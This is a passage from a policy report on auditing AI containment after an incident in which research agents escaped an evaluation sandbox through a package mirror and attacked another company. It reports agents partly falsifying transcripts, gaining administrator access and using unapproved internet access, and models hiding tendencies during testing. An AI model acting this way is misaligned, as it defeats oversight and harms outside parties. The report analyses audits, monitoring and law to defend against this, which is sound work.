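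Agents must not be able to write or edit these records. METR and Redwood found transcripts that agents had partly falsified, and an agent with control of a machine could alter a configuration file stored there. A separate system should therefore write the records and store them where the workload can't reach them.

Good records also make it easier to tell whether an old audit still applies. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. A company could do this by computing a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any setting changes, for the configuration the auditor approved and comparing it with the fingerprint of each new run's configuration. If they differ, the approval doesn't cover the run, and someone has to check what changed.

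The auditor's own report should include similar details. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends stating who the auditor was, what the evaluation covered, which methods and resources the auditor used, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work. A reader could then see whether "no route found" for the mirror came after two hours of testing in a sandbox or two weeks with control of the mirror.

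### What a clean result can't prove

Kaur offers a way to calculate how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Let *q₁* be the chance that one trial reveals a problem if the problem exists, and *q₀* the chance that it raises the same alarm if it doesn't. After *n* independent clean trials, the odds that the problem exists change by a factor of

((1 − *q₁*) / (1 − *q₀*))ⁿ

A factor of 1 means the trials provided no information, and a factor near 0 is strong reassurance. Kaur's example uses 520 test prompts to judge whether a model produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If none of the 520 produces harmful output, the factor is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 43 percent.

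The same reasoning explains why thousands of uneventful evaluation runs are weak evidence that a network is sealed. Suppose, roughly in line with Irregular's figures, that an open environment leads to one break-in per 10,000 runs and a sealed one leads to none. A thousand clean runs give a factor of 0.90, so an auditor who started at 50 percent would still think it 48 percent likely that the environment is open. Now suppose the auditor makes one connection attempt that would succeed 99 times out of 100 in an open environment. If it fails, the factor is 0.01 and the probability drops to about 1 percent.

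The questionnaire does worst because a company that sincerely believes its environment is sealed will say so whether or not it is. The factor is therefore 1, however many people the auditor asks.

Unknown flaws are hard to rule out for the same reason. If a red team, a group hired to attack a system, has a 30 percent chance of finding a usable flaw that exists, then finding none multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.7, which lowers a 50 percent suspicion to 41 percent. The 30 percent is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for a package server under attack by frontier models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says only that red teams sometimes fail to find vulnerabilities.

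Kaur's analysis, a single-author preprint, assumes independent trials. Agents that share a message board are not independent, because one agent's discovery changes what all the others do. A thousand tests of single agents could find no problems without showing what a thousand agents would do together. The Singapore Consensus likewise warns that systems that behave safely in simple settings can often fail in more complex ones.

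Seth and Sankarapu argue that a model that hides a tendency during evaluation leaves the same behavioural record as a model that never had it, so more testing can't distinguish them. In Kaur's formula, the two chances are then equal and the factor stays at 1. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" when an independent party can't reproduce the check, or when the evidence is too weak to support the claim. "Our agents will not try to escape" is fragile for the second reason. They recommend examining models' internal workings, though they accept that the methods aren't mature enough to solve the problem alone.

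They also accept behavioural tests for narrow, well-specified properties, which helps the containment auditor. "This machine cannot reach that address" is such a property, and an outsider can repeat the test for it. An audit built from such claims doesn't have to establish the model's goals.

Two papers from November state the general limit formally. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) treats safety as a claim that nothing bad happens for any input after any number of steps, which logicians call a Π₁ claim. One escape disproves it, but no finite list of passed tests can prove it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) demonstrates part of this with a program that counts down before doing something forbidden. However long the tester watches, some version of the program waits longer.

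Those results are less discouraging than they sound. Few real programs misbehave only after testing ends, although a model that recognises a test might. More importantly, *Safety Is Π₁* applies its conclusion to paths that nobody can list. Nobody can list everything an agent might do with a complicated package server connected to the internet. If the company cuts the connection, the remaining paths may be few enough for an auditor to check each one. The limits of testing are therefore a reason to prefer simple networks.

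### Layers that fail separately

Even a simple network can contain an unknown flaw, so the usual safeguard is a second barrier. If each barrier has a 10 percent chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, both fail 1 percent of the time, but if one mistake can defeat both, the chance of losing both may remain close to 10 percent. Before the breach, OpenAI had a sandbox and an outbound firewall, but the mirror gave agents a way around both.

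An auditor can test whether two layers are separate by switching one off in a copy of the environment and repeating the connection test. The other layer should still block everything. The auditor should also check who controls each layer. Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster on July 19, so a second firewall that the cluster's administrators could reconfigure would have offered little extra protection against those agents.

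Changes made after the audit need a different remedy. Brundage and colleagues suggest periodic deep reviews for matters that change slowly, such as governance, new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring for settings that change quickly. Under this scheme, the outbound connection test would run before every evaluation, as Anthropic now asks of its evaluators, and any message that got through would automatically block the evaluation.

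OpenAI says it is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, and tripwires, which are decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack its defences and find weaknesses, and it wants these attacks to become continuous. In August its existing security teams were still carrying out the first assessments. Models are good at finding flaws, so it makes sense to use them as testers, but the company would still be checking itself.

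The outside auditor would then have to check the automated tests. A long run of passing results could mean that the network is sealed or that the tests have stopped working. To find out which, the auditor can open a route out of a copy of the environment, without telling the team that runs the tests, and see how long it takes for someone to notice.

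## What enacted laws require outside reviewers to examine

As of December 2026, Illinois had the only US law requiring AI developers to hire an independent auditor, and that requirement begins in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires such audits. The European Union expects outside evaluation of some models and lets officials order evaluations of their own. None of these laws mentions package mirrors, so a reviewer would have examined OpenAI's mirror only under a more general duty.

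### The annual audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with section 10. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

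Section 10 is mostly about the company's frontier AI framework, a published document on how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the response to serious incidents, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models internally, such as a model getting around oversight. The company must also follow its framework, so the auditor has to compare the document with what the company does.

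The Act clearly covers models that a company uses only internally. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whether or not the company releases the model. The experimental model behind most of the July agents would very probably qualify, although OpenAI never meant to put it into production.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result.

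The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the Act. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Firewall rules, permission settings and incident tickets are all materials, so the auditor could review a configuration or trace an old alert. The Act doesn't expressly allow the auditor to run a connection test from the mirror, and if the company refused, the auditor would have to argue that the audit was impossible without it.

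After the audit, the company has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the company's redactions still apply. The Act exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, but it doesn't give the state a right to obtain one.

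The report must describe material deviations from section 10 and recommend improvements, but the Act doesn't require the company to adopt the recommendations by any date or to let the auditor check the fixes. A company that violates its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the audit duty covers, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

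### Whether an Illinois auditor would have looked at the mirror

Suppose the Act had been fully in force and an auditor had visited OpenAI in the spring of 2026. If OpenAI had promised in its framework that cyber evaluations run with no route to the internet, the auditor could have checked that claim against the mirror's firewall rules, which would have disproved it. But if OpenAI had promised only "appropriate isolation", the auditor could have read the same rules and found no deviation.

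The Act requires a company's framework to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard for a sandbox. Companies have a reason to word their frameworks vaguely, because they can be fined for breaking specific promises. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but that requirement is little help for containment until somebody writes standards for it.

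Another difficulty is that a catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Qualifying causes include unsupervised cyberattacks and models evading their developer's control. But before July, a company could have sincerely believed that a package server posed no risk on that scale, and nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has reported suggests that the breach came close to causing that much harm.

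The required "detailed assessment" of internal controls would have given an auditor a better chance of finding the failures, because it covers whether senior staff have the authority to implement the company's duties. A thorough auditor might have asked what those staff knew about agents misusing the research network. By July the answer would have been revealing, but a spring audit could at best have found the May observations.

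The Act would have allowed an auditor to examine the mirror but would not have required it. Legislators are very unlikely to have had this case in mind, since DLA Piper (2026) was already analysing the enacted law on July 22, one day after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

The Act covers an outside evaluator's systems even less. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so a developer could send a model to Irregular without publishing the report that a new deployment requires. The audit must consider how contractors carry out the developer's duties, so an auditor could ask Anthropic how it knew that Irregular's sandboxes were sealed. But the Act gives the auditor no clear right to test Irregular's machines.

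The Act bars retaliation against covered employees who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities, to a superior, or to a colleague with the authority to investigate, but it doesn't list the auditor. An employee who mentioned an odd message board to the auditor would need some other source of protection. OpenAI's firing of three researchers in the autumn suggests that this gap could matter.

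### California regulates auditors but doesn't require audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework much like the one in Illinois. It covers internal use, and developers must periodically send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess risks. SB 53 does not require an auditor to check any of this, so the state would have learned about the mirror only if OpenAI had recognised the problem and chosen to report it.

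Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 1, 2028 how auditors can apply to become designated IVOs and what would make them lose the designation. This is more modest than the description in the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, which calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments.

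SB 813 may still encourage some developers to volunteer for an audit, because an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. The criteria for IVOs refer to a model or system "in operation", which fits a released product better than an experimental model in a research network. A working group that includes engineers from competing AI companies will advise on the standards, so the agency could well hear from people who run such networks.

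Of the state laws, SB 813 comes closest to requiring checks on the reviewers' own security. The agency must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it writes the procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. An IVO that left a test environment open to the internet could presumably lose its designation. But the rule would have applied to Irregular only if it had become an IVO. A firm can sell tests of hacking ability without auditing anyone's controls, so it doesn't need to become one.

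The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), unregistered auditors can't sell or conduct covered audits from that date. Registered auditors must stay independent, and the state can investigate them, remove them from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. An earlier version of the bill barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to go easy on it.

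Neither law would have required OpenAI to undergo an outside review. The laws may make later audits more trustworthy if another law requires those audits. DLA Piper notes that Virginia has also told officials to study whether an IVO system is feasible.

### New York from January 2027

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to file disclosures, publish and follow frameworks, and report safety incidents, as Davis Polk explains. The act does not require an audit. As in Illinois, penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

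IRMI points out that the law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A released chatbot will almost always meet that condition. An experimental model that a company trains and runs entirely in other states might not, so OpenAI could perhaps have argued that the law did not cover most of the July agents. Illinois uses similar wording for its annual disclosure filing but not for its framework and audit duties.

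A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might ask companies for more detail about their test environments, but the companies would supply it themselves, and OpenAI sincerely thought its environment was isolated.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, but doesn't itself require outsiders to do the testing. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

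Companies can show that they comply by signing the general-purpose AI code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to testing a model for systemic risks themselves and having qualified independent evaluators test it too. A company can skip the independent testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one.

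These evaluators examine the model, so in July's case they would probably have done something like METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave no information about the mirror. The code also expects signatories, after releasing a model, to give some outside evaluators versions of it with few safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure how dangerous the model is, but it puts those versions on more networks like Irregular's.

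The code's security measures come closer to covering the mirror. They include sandboxes around models and, in some circumstances, outside security reviews, but their purpose is to stop people, or the model itself, from stealing the model's weights. A reviewer checking whether weights could leave the research network might well have noticed that the mirror could contact any address, but could also have concentrated on the storage where OpenAI keeps the weights and never looked at the mirror, a package server that holds none.

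It is debatable whether the Act covers a model that is never released outside the company. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 covers risks that arise from a model's development, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat all the provider's work on a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. The experimental model might therefore be covered if it shared a base with a model OpenAI had already released.

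Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, a power no US state has. It can do this when the company's information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. If the result is bad, the Commission can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

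This power is much stronger than anything in Illinois law, but the office has to decide to use it. Before July, regulators in Brussels had no particular reason to examine OpenAI's package mirror. Even after an alert, OpenAI could have disputed whether the article's provision for evaluating the model also covers the network around it. The Commission could reasonably reply that the danger from a hacking agent depends partly on what it can reach.

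The code relies on the developer to address the security of an outside evaluator's systems. Signatories should consider security when they give evaluators access to a model, which gives signatories grounds to set conditions. The code does not require a separate reviewer to visit the evaluator.

The UK has no comparable law. No statute there requires an outside review of a developer's test network or of UK AISI's own.

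| Law | Required outside review | Models used only internally | Research and test networks | Outside evaluators' systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Model evaluations for signatories, with exceptions; official evaluations if the AI Office chooses | Arguable | Mainly to prevent theft of the model | Through the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit from 2028 | Yes | Depends largely on the company's framework | Through the developer |
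| California SB 53 | None | Yes | Only in the company's own account | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None | No duty | No duty | Some rules for IVOs and registered auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | None | If the model has a link to New York | Only in the company's own account | No |
| UK | None | No duty | No duty | No duty |

### Incident reports are a separate duty

An audit can find a weakness before anyone exploits it, whereas a duty to report applies only after an incident. Reporting could still have helped here, because OpenAI had two internal incidents before the attack on Hugging Face.

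Illinois requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. New York also allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU code allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. If each of OpenAI's discoveries had been reportable on the day it was made, the deadlines would have been as follows.

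| Discovery | 72 hours (Illinois, New York) | 5 days (EU code) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27: alert about the ExploitGym run | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| July 5: full compromise of the mirror | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |
| July 20: OpenAI identifies itself as the attacker | July 23 | July 25 | August 4 |

Agents first took secrets from Hugging Face's servers on July 11. The deadlines for reporting the first two discoveries fall before that date under Illinois, New York and EU law, and after it under California law. The third discovery came too late for a report to prevent the harm, and OpenAI went public the next day anyway.

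But the first two discoveries probably weren't reportable. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident under Illinois law require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests might not apply. To report the discoveries, though, OpenAI would still have had to recognise deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk in activity that its on-call staff considered part of a cyber evaluation.

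The same definition could exclude the break-ins from Irregular's environments. The agents did damage small companies, but no developer has reported injuries or losses close to $1 billion. If a case did qualify, the developer would have to report it, but Irregular would not unless it trained frontier models itself.

Illinois officials must review the reports they receive and can pass them to other authorities. The Act doesn't let them order a company to stop a test while they investigate. A report on July 8 would have given them three days to understand a package server, and they could only have tried to persuade the company to stop the test.

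Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public disclosure laws, so a company can be fairly candid. But they cover the research network only if the company has assessed it, and in the spring the people writing them might not have heard about the message board.

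### Enforcement by December 2026

No developer has yet had to comply with the Illinois Act's audit requirement. The duty to have a framework also starts on January 1, 2028, so the first auditors may have only a few months of conduct to check against it. Developers must file their first disclosure statements with the state in January 2027. A federal law could later replace some of this work, because Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent and includes independent audits.

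Wilson Sonsini notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois Act, and that New York also bars private lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, though covered employees can sue over retaliation. Hugging Face therefore couldn't have sued OpenAI under the Illinois or New York law for skipping an audit or failing to follow its framework, though it might have claims under other laws. California's attorney general has been able to act since January 2026, but a case under SB 53 would have to concern a framework, a statement or a report, because the law doesn't require an audit.

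In the EU, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, about three weeks after the breach. It has started by requesting information about developers' security practices. The AI Act allows fines for incorrect or incomplete answers to formal requests, which should discourage lying, but honest mistakes are harder to deal with. OpenAI could truthfully have answered in June that its cyber evaluations had no direct internet access. The Commission would also have had to ask about shared services and have someone check the answer.

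## Bills and company proposals for mandatory independent testing

No federal law in the United States requires AI developers to undergo outside review. The most detailed proposal to require it is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on July 23, 2026. Reviewers could examine a research network like OpenAI's more easily under this bill than under the Illinois law, because they would have access to systems as well as documents, and some of them would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. But the bill doesn't mention sandboxes, network access or containment, and it doesn't clearly require a company to fix the problems reviewers find.

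### How the bill changed between June and November

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft on June 4. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited by licensed IVOs every six months. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to this "aggressive auditing regime".

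The sponsors then split the draft, and the part on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, linked the bill to that week's news that an AI system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment", according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill has no rule about testing environments, but most of it was probably written before the disclosure.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published its assessment of the bill, *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, in 2026. Trahan has been rewriting the bill since then.

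| | June 4 draft | July 23 bill | Rewrite reported in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | No reported change |
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | No reported change |
| How often IVOs report | Every six months | At least every six months | Adds audits of AI systems that help build new models |
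| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Wider reporting duties |
| Who can suspend a model | Nobody, in the sponsors' summary | The Secretary of Commerce | No reported change |
| State laws on the same subjects | Blocked for three years | Blocked with no end date | Only weaker laws blocked |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in this bill | No reported change |

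The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows that the draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. The July bill does not include that money, although it may be in one of the other bills. The funding matters for audits because the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an applicant's testing methods are adequate, which takes staff who understand the tests about as well as the applicant does.

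The draft also protected employees who reported violations of federal AI law. That might not have covered someone who told an auditor about a strange message board, because nobody would have known whether the board violated the law. But employees have even less reason to speak up without any protection.

### A check on promises and a check on adequacy

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate reviews. Its rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the company releases them.

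Every "large" frontier developer would need an annual audit of whether it follows its own published framework. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The auditor would not need a licence. This audit closely resembles the one in Illinois and has the same weakness, since it is hard to show that a company has broken its promise if it promised only "appropriate isolation".

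The federal auditor would get better access than the Illinois auditor, though. The Illinois auditor gets "materials", while the federal auditor would get "materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information. Under that wording, an auditor could ask to run a connection test from a package mirror. But the company could answer that access to a system only means looking at its settings, so it would help if the final text said that auditors may run tests.

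The bill would also require "very large" developers, almost certainly including OpenAI and Anthropic, to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the company's framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to detected risks are adequate, so it could reject a framework even if the company had fully followed it. A vague promise about isolation would then count against the company.

A company's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model is allowed to be more dangerous. This test is awkward to apply to the experimental model behind most of the July agents, because OpenAI never meant to put it into production and its benefits were mostly what the researchers hoped to learn from it.

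That model would still fall within the review, because the bill explicitly extends the IVO's work to catastrophic risks from internal use. But a risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, the same high threshold as in Illinois. An IVO could argue that thousands of hacking agents separated from the internet by a single firewall rule pose such a risk. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI would probably have disagreed, and without an incident to cite, the IVO might have conceded.

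The bill does not prescribe testing methods. Each licence applicant would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks, technologies and methods for the Under Secretary to approve or reject. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this flexibility a main strength of the bill because good practice changes quickly. He is right that a statute listing firewall checks would soon be outdated. However, an IVO that planned only to test models for dangerous capabilities and read governance documents could carry out its whole plan without ever inspecting a mirror.

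The Under Secretary could prevent this by regulation. The bill gives the office 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for company frameworks and for IVO assessments. The only security measure the bill names as part of a framework is protecting unreleased model weights, but its list of framework contents is a minimum. A one-sentence requirement in those regulations for machines that run cyber evaluations would give every auditor a standard to check them against.

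### Who could become an IVO

An applicant would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to disclose their funding sources. The company would still choose and hire its own IVO. For the annual compliance audit, the bill bars payment that depends on the result. It doesn't do the same for IVOs, so any such ban would have to come from the regulations.

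Who can do the work would depend on how strictly the Under Secretary interprets "independence". METR depends on companies for access to models, and Irregular has them as customers. A strict interpretation could exclude most of the organisations that have examined a frontier developer from the inside, while a loose one would admit a firm that depends on income from the companies it judges. The bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs exist and how independent they are.

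An IVO may hand part of an assessment to a specialist, who must meet the same rules on conflicts of interest, confidentiality and qualifications. The IVO remains responsible for the result. This would let a small IVO hire network testers for a few weeks rather than keep them on staff.

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives the IVO good reason to report a weak mirror, but also to report everything else it finds, and a company that receives 200 findings may overlook the important one.

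The bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from claims over a catastrophic risk that comes about, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so victims would have little recourse against a careless IVO. The immunity might not cover a case like Hugging Face's, where the harm fell well short of a catastrophe.

The IVO rules also wouldn't apply to outside evaluators like Irregular unless they took on part of an IVO's assessment. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment under the bill. A developer's IVO could ask how the developer knew an evaluator's sandbox was sealed, but it would have no express right to enter the evaluator's network to check.

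### What would happen after a finding

If an IVO had reported on March 2, 2026 that OpenAI's mirror could contact any address on the internet, the Under Secretary and OpenAI would have received the report at the same time. This improves on METR's reviews, where OpenAI could redact the text before anyone else saw it. OpenAI would have had until March 16 to tell the IVO in writing what it had done or intended to do. The IVO would then have had a week to say whether that was enough. By April 1, OpenAI would have had to send the Under Secretary a report that included the IVO's opinion, and to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment.

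Agents first wrote to the mirror on April 20, so the whole exchange would have finished in time.

But OpenAI could have replied that it intended to do nothing. The bill penalises a very large developer that fails to hire an IVO, refuses access, misses a deadline or misrepresents its response, but it doesn't list ignoring a recommendation as a violation. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules might close the gap, but the phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and could refer only to them.

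A promise to act would have had more force. If OpenAI had said it would disconnect the mirror and then left it connected, its statement would have become inaccurate, and the IVO would have had to report the inaccuracy within seven days of determining it. The Under Secretary could also have ordered a special assessment at any time to check whether OpenAI had made the repair. A company that lies in its post-assessment report can owe up to $1 million a day for each violation.

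The same daily limit applies to a company that breaks its own framework. If OpenAI had promised that test machines had no route to the internet, it could have faced fines of up to $46 million for the 46 days between the first known escape through the mirror and the attack on Hugging Face. The Illinois maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Even $46 million is a small expense for a company that qualifies as very large, but a daily fine, unlike a single fine, increases the longer the company delays.

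The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed the IVO model and welcomed the bill, wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Early enforcement is the bill's weakest point. Containment failures are easiest to prevent when someone has found a weakness, such as a flaw in a firewall, before it leads to an incident, but at that stage the bill relies mostly on embarrassment to make companies act.

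Publication may not embarrass the company much either, because the public copy can omit material whose release would harm cybersecurity. Details of a badly configured mirror would qualify until the mirror was fixed. The Under Secretary can review redactions that seem too broad.

### Incident reports and the power to suspend

The FRONTIER Act defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the Illinois law does. Its definition includes "loss of control" of a frontier model even if no one is killed or injured. The exception for behaviour during a test covers only a model that deceives its developer, so a loss of control during a cyber evaluation would count as an incident.

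If OpenAI had treated the discovery on July 5 as a loss of control, its report would have been due on July 8. Counting from the June 27 alert, the deadline would have been June 30. The best opportunity to report came around May 26, when staff saw agents with unapproved internet access. A report within 72 hours of that would have reached the government about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

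The bill doesn't define loss of control, though, so OpenAI could have said that it still controlled agents it could switch off. The people who saw the problem in May would also have had to recognise it as an incident and tell whoever files the reports.

After an incident, the Under Secretary could order an immediate assessment. The government would need the stronger power in section 8 to stop the tests. That section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that identifies such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

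The procedure has two stages. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The company has ten days to apply for a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and the decision must follow within 30 days. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on new findings. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation can carry up to ten years in prison.

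An order can be partial and can depend on specified safeguards. For example, the Secretary could forbid a company to run a model in cyber evaluations until it had disconnected the evaluation network from the internet. An order would also cover modified versions of the model, which is useful because OpenAI's own shutdown in July missed a modified version.

But the Secretary would very likely not have used this power before July 11. On July 5, OpenAI had a compromised package server but no known outside victim. Few officials would have called that an imminent risk of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and a Secretary who did would have had to defend the claim at a hearing. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. It provides no intermediate step between asking for another assessment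 and declaring an emergency.

### The first IVO reports would take about two years

Under the bill's deadlines, a very large developer's first IVO report could arrive about two years after enactment, even if the first licence were issued on the same day as the licensing rules. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write those rules. The developer then has a year from the first licence to hire an IVO, which has six months to deliver its first report. The annual compliance audits could start sooner, since companies must hire an auditor within a year.

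By comparison, agents at OpenAI went from leaving a file on the mirror to attacking another company in less than three months.

The delay makes the dispute over state law relevant to audits. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. If Congress had passed this version in mid-2027, it could have cancelled the Illinois audits due from January 2028 and replaced them with federal ones due by mid-2028. California's rules for registering auditors might have survived, because they apply to auditors rather than developers.

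The November rewrite would avoid that gap. A summary Trahan released on November 19 says that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The full text had not been released by the end of the month. Companies might then face state and federal audits covering much of the same ground. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, said at a panel on December 1 that the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). For a containment audit, a second visit by a different team would be useful as well as burdensome.

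### After the midterm elections

The House referred HB9925 to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Saxena reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote on a combined package. The elections changed that plan. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

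They also cite a Politico report that Trahan may move ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to her changes. One change would add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. Auditors of that work would have to spend time in research environments, where the July failures happened. This change could therefore improve containment more than a stricter rule about released products would, even if that isn't its purpose.

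The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then expires. Trahan's party can set the agenda in the next Congress but can't make law alone. Its Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and neither its House nor its Senate majority is large enough to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for mandatory frontier AI rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government.

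Trahan will also face competing proposals. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting what he calls "a strong AI testing, auditing and disclosure bill". Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their own in November.

### Government tests before release

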